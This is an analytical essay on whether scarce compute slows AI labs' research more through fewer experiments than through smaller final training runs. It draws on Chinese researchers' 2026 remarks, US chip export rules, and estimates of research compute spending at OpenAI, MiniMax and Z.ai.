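# Experiment compute and the pace of research at AI labs with little compute

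## The claim that experiments are a tighter limit than single training runs

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops large AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Labs depend on compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform in data centres, and some have many times more of it than others. Discussion of that difference usually focuses on how large a training run a lab can do and how good the resulting model is. But labs also use compute to run experiments that help them work out how to train models, and some researchers and analysts believe that a shortage holds back these experiments more than any single training run. If they are right, US export controls on advanced chips slow Chinese research more than they limit any single Chinese model.

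Experiments may well be a tighter limit than single training runs, but this is harder to show than it looks. The most accessible evidence is about how much compute experiments take, but the claim is about how much research slows down when a lab has less compute.

### From an idea to a released model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model predicts its training data well. Researchers mostly use trial and error to choose the mix of training data, the layout of the network's calculations, and how far each training step moves the parameters (the learning rate), because they can't work out the best choices from theory.

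Suppose a team has an idea for a form of attention that needs less compute. Attention is the component that relates each word to the words before it in a language model. The team first tests the idea on a proxy model, a small model used to predict how a choice would work in a large one. They train it once with the old attention and once with the new, perhaps with a thousandth of the compute of the model they eventually want, and compare how well the two versions predict text that neither has seen. If the new version does better, they check whether the result depends on the training settings, since the learning rate may happen to suit one version better than the other. They do this with a hyperparameter sweep, a set of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of data per training step), to find the best values. If the idea has several parts,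 they also run ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to measure what it contributes. Teams drop many ideas at this stage.

The surviving changes are then tested on larger models, because a gain at small scale can shrink or vanish at large scale. A gain can also grow. The Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, gives bigger savings the more training compute a lab uses, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. So the team trains models of several sizes and looks at the trend. It also has to test the new attention together with whatever else the lab is considering, since two changes that each help alone may interfere with each other. The lab fixes its recipe only after these tests, and then begins the final training run, which produces the version of the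 model it releases. The term includes post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

Research compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models. It covers experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and final training runs, but not serving users. Experiment compute is research compute used for anything other than final training runs. It includes failed runs, as well as synthetic data unless a source counts that separately. A project's development share is the fraction of its compute that did not go to final training runs.

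### Three claims and the evidence they need

The argument from scarce chips to slow research contains three claims:

- (a) Most research compute goes to experiments.
- (b) Less experiment compute means slower algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that yields the same capability from less training compute.
- (c) The loss from slower algorithmic progress exceeds the loss from smaller final training runs.

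Company accounts and logs of training runs can settle claim (a), provided that everyone agrees on what counts as an experiment. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI labs does go to experiments.

Claim (b) is causal, so accounting records cannot establish it. The ideal evidence would come from comparing two labs with equally good researchers and ideas after one lost most of its chips. The comparison would be of their research velocity, the rate at which each lab turns ideas into tested improvements. But research velocity has no agreed measure, and labs do not give up chips for experiments like this. The available evidence therefore comes from economic models and from comparisons between labs that differ in much else besides compute. The models' results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input (researchers) can replace another (compute).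 When σ is near 0, extra researchers hardly make up for missing chips at all.

A lab can also improve without running the experiments itself. It can use results that another lab paid for, which economists call a spillover. Or it can use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on capability even when the stronger model's methods stay secret. Either could let a lab progress quickly with few experiments, so an outsider cannot tell from its progress how much the lack of experiments slowed it down.

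Claim (c) compares two losses, so they need a common unit. One candidate is training compute, since a method that reaches the same capability with half the compute is worth as much as a run twice the size. Even then, the comparison depends on the period chosen, as the example of two labs below shows.

(a) does not imply (b), because the share of compute used for experiments counts all of them, while a cut falls on the ones the lab values least. A lab that uses 90% of its research compute for experiments may be running many that it could drop with little loss, such as duplicate sweeps or tests of ideas that nobody much believed in. Labs are more likely to run such experiments when their chips would otherwise be idle. If a lab loses half its experiment compute and drops the least informative half of its experiments, progress slows by much less than half. Conversely, a lab might use only 20%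 of its compute for experiments and still find that they limited its progress.

The step from (a) to (c) is valid under strong assumptions. Suppose the quality of a model is proportional to E^α × F^β, where E is experiment compute and F is the compute of the final training run. A lab that divides a fixed total optimally will set E/F = α/β. If it chooses a split of 90 to 10, then α is nine times β, and cutting only E tenfold does as much harm as cutting only F tenfold nine times in a row. A large share for experiments would therefore show that they matter more than the final run, if the lab has judged its returns correctly and if returns follow this formula across a tenfold range.

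Neither condition is safe to assume. Managers guess at the value of experiments. Experimental results also stay useful after the model they were obtained for, so part of the 90% is an investment in later models, but the formula credits all of it to the current one. Without the formula, an optimal split implies only that the last unit of compute is worth the same in either use, so losing one unit from experiments would do as much harm as losing one from the final run, whatever the shares.

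### Two labs

A chip shortage reduces a lab's total compute, and the lab decides how to divide the cut between experiments and training runs. Suppose Lab A has 1,000 units of research compute a year and Lab B has 100, and each puts 10% into its final training run.

| | Compute per run | Runs at Lab A | Runs at Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tests | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Medium tests | 1 | 200 | 20 |
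| Large tests | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Final training run | 100 (A), 10 (B) | 1 | 1 |

Lab B's 90 units of experiment compute go to 100 screening tests (10 units), 20 medium tests (20 units) and 6 large ones (60 units). It can match the size of Lab A's final run only by giving up every experiment in the table. If it instead puts 50 units into the final run, it comes within a factor of two of Lab A, but its experiment compute falls to an eighteenth of Lab A's. Someone who knows only the size of each lab's largest run would call the labs nearly equal. Experiments are the tighter limit in this sense, because a lab can enlarge one run by concentrating its compute there but can't use the same method to enlarge the total for everything else it wants to try.

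The table assumes that a test takes the same amount of compute at both labs. Lab B might decide that 10-unit tests are too large for a lab planning a 10-unit model, and shrink all its experiments by a factor of ten. It could then run as many tests as Lab A, but it would miss ideas that help only in large models and might adopt some that fail in them. That loss is tolerable if Lab B is content with small models but serious if it means to reach the frontier later. How serious depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, and much of the disagreement over claim (b) is about that.

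Claim (c) can be false over one model generation and true over five, so anyone who asserts it should name the period. Lab B's final run is a tenth the size of Lab A's, and the full penalty for that applies from its first model. The penalty for slower research starts at nothing and compounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lab A's methods become three times as efficient each year and Lab B's only twice. Lab A then gains a factor of 1.5 a year, and the research penalty takes about 5.7 years to reach the factor of ten that Lab B lost on run size at the outset. If Lab B's methods didn't improve at all, it would take just over two years. If spillovers let Lab B copy enough to keep pace, the research penalty never grows as large as the run-size penalty.

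### Who is short of compute, and by how much

Here, a compute-poor lab is one with about a tenth or less of the compute of the leading labs, which is close to Epoch AI's usage. Epoch's main example is that Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. These budgets include the cost of serving users, so the gap in research compute could be smaller or larger than tenfold.

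*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives estimates, which its publisher Epoch AI calls tentative, of the leading labs' compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are harder to estimate because they share chips with the rest of their companies. OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later, so its stock grew roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute is some 20 months behind in compute. Such a lab at the end of 2025 had about what OpenAI had in the spring of 2024, which was enough compute to repeat the research OpenAI was doing then.

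Chinese labs are not necessarily short of compute, either. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to testimony that Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Alibaba's planned spending per year is, on average, more than a fifth of Microsoft's, though neither figure measures how much compute Alibaba's model developers get to use.

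The terms on which Chinese labs can legally get chips changed twice in 2026. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has never allowed sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including the older H200, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Beijing, which wants its companies to buy domestic chips, then held up the imports. The first H200s arrived only in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each and some 600,000 more were in Hong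 Kong, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. The obvious alternative had been to rent chips in data centres abroad, which Chinese companies appeared free to do, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, but BIS now maintains that its rules had forbidden this since 2023. Since 19 November a new rule has required a licence for covered chips in any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Existing services have 90 days to obtain one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s,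 according to TechCrunch's conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That leaves chips made in China, which took 41% of the Chinese market in 2025. Chan cites plans for 750,000 of Huawei's latest Ascend chips and 500,000 chips from its rival Cambricon in 2026, but Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines and struggle to produce in volume.

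Ten thousand H200s, which by that conversion match about as many H100s, come to less than 1% of OpenAI's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Domestic chips make up only part of the shortfall. Most of Huawei's chips are made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Blablová and Rahman (2025) note in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that reportedly fewer than half of the chips SMIC produces work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC for the same generation of manufacturing process. Huawei's chips have also had poor utilization (the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves) in large clusters. Blablová and Rahman add that developers complain of frequent crashes and thin documentation, and that ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve users on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Unstable software is a particular problem for experiments,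 which often run new code.

How far the November rule widens the gap will depend on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Chan attributes the shortage both to export controls and to a lack of capital, especially at start-ups. A lab that could not pay for more chips would run few experiments even if Washington let it buy them.

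## What researchers in China and the West say

Researchers know which experiments their lab turned down for lack of chips, and outsiders can rarely find this out. Researchers are therefore the obvious people to ask about claim (b), that less experiment compute slows algorithmic progress. But few have publicly described particular experiments, and most who talk about compute have some reason to want more of it.

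### Lin Junyang on research at Qwen

Several leading Chinese developers discussed the compute shortage on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a panel that US compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours", according to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research for the next generation of models, while Qwen used the vast majority of its compute to meet delivery requirements. Asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the field in three to five years, Lin said 20% and called that very optimistic.

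Lin's "ours" could mean China's compute, Alibaba's or only the Qwen team's. The spending plans of Alibaba and Microsoft differ by less than a factor of ten, so he may have meant the share of Alibaba's chips that his team gets to use. He also knows Qwen's compute first-hand, but not OpenAI's.

In a talk at the same summit, Lin said that Qwen's small open models began with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The team had built it for its own pre-training experiments because it lacked the resources to run all of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. A junior colleague then persuaded Lin to release it, saying that many master's and PhD students also lacked the resources for experiments at 7 billion parameters and that a smaller model might help them graduate on time.

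Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. On the same text, a model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore takes about a quarter of the compute of one with 7 billion, so the team could run nearly four small tests with the compute needed for one 7-billion-parameter test. If it also shortened the text in proportion to the model, it could run about 15. Qwen responded to the shortage by shrinking its tests, as Lab B could in the earlier example. Lin mentioned no case in which the small model misled the team about the large one. His account is evidence that limited compute shaped Qwen's experiments, but not that it slowed them, since rich labs use proxy models too.

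Lin also saw some benefit in the shortage. He said that rich labs sometimes waste GPUs by training many things that turn out to be useless, and that they have little incentive to optimise their algorithms together with the systems that run them, as poor labs must. But people can call those training runs a waste only in hindsight. A lab that tests a hundred ideas to find five good ones could have avoided the other 95 tests only if it could have picked out the five in advance. Lin gave no reason to think that Qwen's researchers can do this.

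His point about efficiency has more support. White (2026), chief technology officer of the PyTorch Foundation, visited Chinese labs and reports in *Eight Days in China* that the export controls slowed brute-force scaling but pushed the labs towards more efficient designs. White gives the example of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which needs only 27% of the arithmetic its predecessor needed to produce an answer when the input is a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

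It is unclear whether scarcity caused such savings. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese lab 01.AI, credits DeepSeek's low costs to its origins in High-Flyer, a quantitative trading firm. He says this background helped the team cut overhead through scheduling and careful management of GPU memory. In The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*, Lee roughly estimates that DeepSeek's models may trail their US rivals by about 10% in capability while costing 5% to 10% as much. If Lee is right about why DeepSeek's costs are low, the lab would have been unusually efficient even with plenty of chips, and could have used the savings to run more experiments.

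### Compute or people

The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, came closest to stating claim (b) outright. Explaining why he was optimistic about new methods in 2026, he said that compute at every leading model company grows about tenfold a year, so people have more GPUs and run more experiments, one of which may suddenly lead to a breakthrough. (Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI suggest growth of about fourfold a year.) He offered no evidence that more experiments lead to more breakthroughs.

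Yao Shunyu, a principal AI researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, thought the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead was quite high. He named compute as one of the conditions, citing lithography and the software for Chinese chips, but he put more weight on people, or "subjective factors". He said Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. They are confident they can work out pre-training within months, and once a new approach exists they can improve on it with very few GPUs. Far fewer want to work on long-term memory or continual learning (models that go on learning after training), where nobody knows whether success is possible.

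Nathan Lambert, an American researcher, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he similarly describes them as excellent at solving problems for which a proof of concept exists elsewhere. Some technical leaders told him that more ambitious research would require changes to education and incentives too large to expect soon, but extra chips wouldn't bring about those changes.

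Caution and lack of compute are hard to tell apart, however, because a shortage gives even bold researchers a reason to be cautious. Suppose a risky project takes 10 units of compute and has a 5% chance of success. Lab A, with 1,000 units, can put a fifth of its compute into 20 such projects and have a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Lab B, with 100 units, could put all its compute into ten and still have a 60% chance that none succeeds. Lab B's managers would be sensible to choose safer work, and a visitor might mistake that choice for a national trait. One test would be whether Chinese companies with plenty of compute take more risks than those with little. Yao didn't make that comparison, but he said research culture may differ more among US labs than between US and Chinese ones. He also pointed out that OpenAI started on this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023, so part of the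 difference may be due to a late start.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned the summit against reading too much into the success of Chinese open models, because most of the best American models are closed. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that the gap might still be widening. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he said only that it "may not have narrowed". The translations also differ on how far universities used to trail industry in GPUs: the gap Tang recalled was ten-thousandfold in one version and a thousandfold in the other. ChinaTalk also cut the transcript by half. The speakers' general positions are still clear, but an argument shouldn't depend on a single phrase or number from the panel.

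Tang did not blame the gap on compute. He argued that further scaling still brings gains, but that a lab might spend one or two billion for very little improvement. He wanted labs to look for methods that yield more intelligence per unit of investment. He also acknowledged a gap in research at company labs and hoped the government could help free people like Lin from delivery work.

An older survey is closer to Yao's view. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who ranked talent above compute. But the survey covered the field in general, where many projects need few chips, so it is weak evidence about labs that now have hundreds of thousands of them.

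### Liang Wenfeng's explanation of DeepSeek's lag

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disagrees with Yao. In a Chinese interview in July 2024, he said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Two years later, he told investors that the biggest gap between China and the United States was in resources, and that differences in talent, models and applications could all be traced back to computing power. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs, such as H100s. His remarks to investors come from minutes cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, as relayed in EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha*.

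According to the same minutes, DeepSeek estimates that it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, puts the lag at six to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole.

If Liang's numbers are right, compute alone doesn't determine a lab's capability. Twenty thousand GPUs are just over 1% of OpenAI's estimated stock at the end of 2025. At fourfold growth a year, that would put DeepSeek more than three years behind OpenAI in compute, at least twice the lag that Liang claims in capability. More efficient methods, results from other labs or distillation could explain the difference. Liang may also be underestimating the lag.

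He was speaking to investors about a funding round that raised over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). A founder raising money would rather blame a lag on something money can buy than on his own staff. The press also reported his remarks piecemeal. OhmyNews' *엔비디아와 다른 길을 가겠다는 화웨이의 선언* (2026), a Korean commentary, criticizes outlets for seizing on his statement that it takes four Huawei chips to replace one of Nvidia's and leaving out his promise to close the gap with software. By that account, he thinks the only problem with Chinese chips is that factories can't make enough of them.

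Liang was most concrete about the limit on model size. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that he said DeepSeek's compute supports only models on the order of ten billion parameters, and that training much larger ones would take far more compute than it can currently get. He probably meant the parameters used for each token, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total but, as White notes, uses only 49 billion of them per token. The compute per token depends mainly on the parameters in use. If that is what he meant, his complaint is about large training runs, which are supposed to be the looser of the two limits.

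### What labs told visitors in 2026

Lambert reports that everyone he met was "limited in progress" by not having more Nvidia chips, and that the labs would obviously buy more if they could. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* also concludes that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI, and mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese industry. Both authors toured the labs in late April and early May in a group of American and British writers and researchers, and White travelled with them. Their reports agree partly because they sat in many of the same meetings, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than several independent reports would be.

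Visitors to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July heard a calmer account. Labs still wanted better chips but had reorganised their work around the shortage, which *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) calls "a managed condition rather than a crisis". One burden was the time engineers spent adapting models to Chinese chips. Counts of GPUs don't include this time, but it can slow research just as running fewer experiments would, because people who are porting code aren't testing ideas. Labs were also still training their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware through partners abroad. BIS's November rule now restricts that route, so the shortage may since have become harder to manage.

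The labs had conflicting motives. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, written by a participant in the spring tour, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression and hoped to win customers abroad. That would lead them to play down any weakness. Meanwhile, companies that want Washington to relax its restrictions gain from stressing how much these hurt. The most common request from Graylin and colleagues' Chinese contacts was to remove firms from US sanctions and export-control lists. Several contacts also argued that the restrictions harm safety by leaving labs with fewer resources for testing.

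Specific accounts of how a lab uses its chips are better evidence than general complaints, which are easy to slant in either direction. Technicians at Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, told the spring group that they saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligent models because of the company's compute constraints. This is a rare example of a lab naming a line of research that it skips and giving compute as the reason. But the same technicians called AI safety research "overrated", so they might have skipped it even with much more compute.

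White heard of two teams at one Chinese company that were running separate experiments on the same problem and refusing to share intermediate results, each hoping to show better numbers at the next internal demonstration. He doesn't name the company, and it may be one of those with more compute, but it was evidently running duplicate experiments it could have done without.

Universities are shorter of compute than the labs. According to White, Tsinghua lacks enough for deep experimental research and relies on partnerships with companies. Kevin Xu, another member of the group, says in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that professors send their PhD students to AI labs for a year or two because no university has enough compute to develop the students' ideas. The students work there as interns with full access to the lab's chips.

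### Complaints from labs with far more compute

Xu writes that the Chinese hosts' jaws "literally dropped" at one meeting when the visitors told them roughly how many GPUs OpenAI has per researcher. Xu doesn't publish the number. White puts DeepSeek's staff at about 300 and Liang puts its GPUs at about 20,000, which works out to around 67 GPUs per employee, including those it needs to serve users.

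Xu adds that researchers at OpenAI and every other Western lab would still complain about how little compute they have. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, did so publicly when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research had become harder to do. OpenAI's stock of chips was growing fast that year, so the team's shortage came from how the company divided its compute rather than a company-wide shortage.

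Researchers at rich labs may complain about a shortage of compute because extra experiments remain valuable even at OpenAI's scale, in which case they are probably worth even more at a lab with a hundredth of the chips. But researchers may also complain because they don't pay for the compute they use at work, and people tend to ask for more of anything that is free. Either explanation would lead to complaints at every lab, rich or poor, so the complaints are weak evidence of how much research would slow after a cut. It would be more useful to ask researchers which experiments they would drop if they lost half their compute, and what they think those experiments would have taught them.

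### Serving users as a rival use

At AGI-Next, Lin complained mainly that serving users leaves little compute for research. Serving users takes chips because a model does new calculations for every answer. A lab with many users can therefore have little compute for research even when its total looks respectable. If one lab has ten times the chips of another and uses half of them for research, while the smaller lab has only a fifth left after serving its users, the larger lab has 25 times as much research compute.

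"Delivery" may cover more than answering users, though. In Geopolitechs' summary, the compute goes mostly to delivering on current projects, which could include training models that customers have asked for. In his talk, Lin said phone manufacturers had told Qwen that 7 billion parameters were too many and 1.8 billion too few, so the team made them a model in between. That final training run competed for chips with research on later models. On either reading of "delivery", Lin was complaining that current business takes compute away from long-range research. He didn't say that Qwen lacked the compute for ablations on the models it was about to release.

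Other labs told Xu that they divide their compute very differently. Some said they split their total compute 3:1:1 between research, pre-training and post-training, and others said they put about half of their total into research. Xu doesn't name any of these labs. If pre-training and post-training here mean final training runs, the first group has a development share of 60%. But a 3:1:1 split of total compute leaves nothing for serving users, so these labs must have left serving out of the count or done it on other chips. Lin was speaking for a team whose company runs a large cloud business, and delivery may well take a smaller share of compute at a start-up.

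Xu thinks that favouring research is the right response to scarcity, because a failed large run is ruinous for a lab with enough compute for only a few, and small tests make a large run more likely to succeed. If labs with little compute do protect their experiments, the shortage limits the size and number of their final runs more than it limits their research. The usual argument is that a shortage harms experiments more than the released model.

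Users and researchers compete less for compute when they need different chips. Lambert heard Huawei's chips praised for serving users but not as a replacement for Nvidia's in training. According to White, about 80% of the compute at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is Nvidia's and 20% is Huawei's, and the Huawei part mainly serves users. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for serving but rarely for pre-training large models. Moving users to Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for experiments, but serving on domestic chips may be expensive. Huawei compensates for weak individual chips by linking thousands together, which Graylin and colleagues consider a viable way to speed up training but much less effective at lowering the cost of each token served.

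Revenue from serving models can also pay for research. Chinese labs release many models for free but sell access to their strongest ones, which White attributes to the need to pay for GPUs. Graylin and colleagues found that text services bring in little revenue within China and that growth comes from customers abroad. Paying customers abroad may fund more compute than they use, while free users in China take up chips without bringing in revenue. Qwen's consumer app had 203 million monthly users in the spring of 2026, according to White. DeepSeek is under less pressure to sell. It has no conventional business model, according to Graylin and colleagues, and White reports that its business team has fewer than ten people.

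The shortage Lin describes is therefore partly a commercial choice. Alibaba could move chips from customers to Qwen's researchers right away if it were willing to lose some of those customers. If the US government let it buy more chips, it might use them to serve more customers, which would leave Qwen's researchers little better off.

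## What company accounts show about research compute

Lin gave no figures for how Alibaba divides its compute. A few other companies have disclosed their spending on research compute, either to investors or in filings for a stock-market listing. These disclosures are the best evidence on claim (a), that most research compute goes to experiments, but no company reports how much of the spending goes to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the share was less than a quarter at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

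### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 came to about $5 billion. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion is part of a larger sum. Epoch assumed a two-year spread and counted $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training.

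For most of OpenAI's final training runs, Epoch estimated how much arithmetic the run took and converted that into dollars. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, it had better evidence about the hardware, so it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $390 million, which is most of the estimated total for all the final runs. That total was about $480 million, or 9.6% of research compute.

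The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the two-year spread is a guess. A four-year spread would put research compute at $7 billion and the share of final runs at about 7%. Taking the $1 billion at face value would make the share 12%. Final runs would take up half the total only if OpenAI had spent several times as much on GPT-4.5 as Epoch supposes.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

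MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used those accounts to repeat the analysis in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They matched each company's spending over four quarters to the models it released over the four quarters starting one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it.

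To price the final runs, they started from estimates of each model's training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications) and applied this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip actually performs in an hour. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilization, it performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour, so a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 4.5 million GPU-hours. At $2.25 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $10 million.

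| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | Jul 2024 to Jun 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share of final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final training runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

The dollar amounts in the last two rows, calculated from the shares, allow spending to be compared across labs. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs, but 41 times as much on everything else. It spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 24 times as much on everything else. On these estimates, the two Chinese labs were further behind OpenAI in experiments than in final runs, as Lab B was when it concentrated its compute on one run. Xu's hosts had led him to expect the opposite from labs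 with few chips. However, the difference for Z.ai is well within the margin of error, and the difference for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model.

### How far off the estimates could be

Denain and Wu don't know what utilization either company achieved or what prices it paid. For pre-training, they assume a utilization of 15% to 35% and the same price range as in the OpenAI estimate, $1.50 to $3. The run in the example would cost about $5 million at the highest utilization and lowest price, and $22 million at the lowest utilization and highest price. Both extremes at once are unlikely, so they drew 50,000 random combinations. Under their assumptions, the cost of a given run varies about threefold between the 10th and 90th percentiles. They also reasonably assume that a lab which pays a high price for one run pays it for all of them, so these errors don't average out over a company's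 models. For Z.ai, a threefold range around 12.3% runs from about 7% to 21%.

The cost of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, is harder to estimate. The model spends much of that time generating answers, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pre-training does. Denain and Wu put utilization at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a tenth of a model's FLOP went to reinforcement learning, using the middle of the appendix's range instead of the middle of the main text's would raise the cost of the whole run by nearly half. Even then, Z.ai's final runs would take up less than a fifth of its research compute.

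MiniMax's figure is the least certain, because the company has published too little about its video model Hailuo 02 for a firm estimate of the model's training compute. Denain and Wu's median estimate of the training cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this estimate plausible because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more. This is a loose argument for an estimate that strongly affects the result. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

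But Denain and Wu point out that 12.2% is too low for MiniMax's other models, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation and left its experiments in. If a third of the research compute went to Hailuo, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%. If Hailuo 02 really cost $51 million, MiniMax's final runs would come to just under half of its research compute, and claim (a) would barely hold for the company.

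The spending totals are less reliable than one would expect of figures from company filings. On a separate page, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months plus the previous quarter. The two figures can't both be right, because MiniMax was still training models in late 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct and spending in the missing quarter matched the average of the other three, the twelve-month total was about $189 million, and final runs made up about 17% of it.

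Z.ai's total has a similar problem. Epoch's separate page puts its research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the half-year before. That jump is hard to reconcile with the company's R&D expenses, which grew by 45% between 2024 and 2025. A change in how Z.ai got its compute may partly explain it. According to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology (the name Z.ai used at its listing), the company mainly leased computing equipment in 2024 and recorded it as capital expenditure, then switched to buying computing as a service. Denain and Wu count only the services. Adding all of Z.ai's capital expenditure for 2024, about $64 million, would lower final runs' share of the total to between 9% and 10%.

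Both corrections raise research compute and lower the share of final runs, so they strengthen claim (a). They also bring MiniMax closer to OpenAI and Z.ai, which leaves a smaller gap that could be explained by MiniMax copying other labs' results instead of running its own experiments.

### What counts as everything else

Compute spending roughly measures chip time, and an hour of chip time yields less arithmetic in an experiment than in a final training run. Chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs crash and while researchers look for bugs, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy. If experiments achieved a third of the utilization of final runs, final runs would account for 24% of OpenAI's research FLOP rather than 9.6%, and for 47% of MiniMax's.

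Dollars are probably the better unit for measuring the effect of a chip shortage, because a chip that sits idle while a researcher fixes a bug is unavailable to anyone else. But a lab short of chips could run more experiments on the ones it has by scheduling them more tightly, as Kai-Fu Lee believes DeepSeek did. Spending on experiments therefore overstates how much testing a lab must give up when it loses chips.

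The remainder also includes much that few people would call an experiment. Neither the investor documents nor the listing accounts separate out synthetic data, which may take a lot of compute to generate and is used directly to train the released model. The remainder also includes large models that a lab finishes but decides not to release, and models that it trains for particular customers. Denain and Wu think these customer models make little difference, because companies probably build them with a small amount of extra training on top of models they have already released. This assumption matters more for Z.ai than for the other two companies, because Z.ai made 74% of its 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' own premises.

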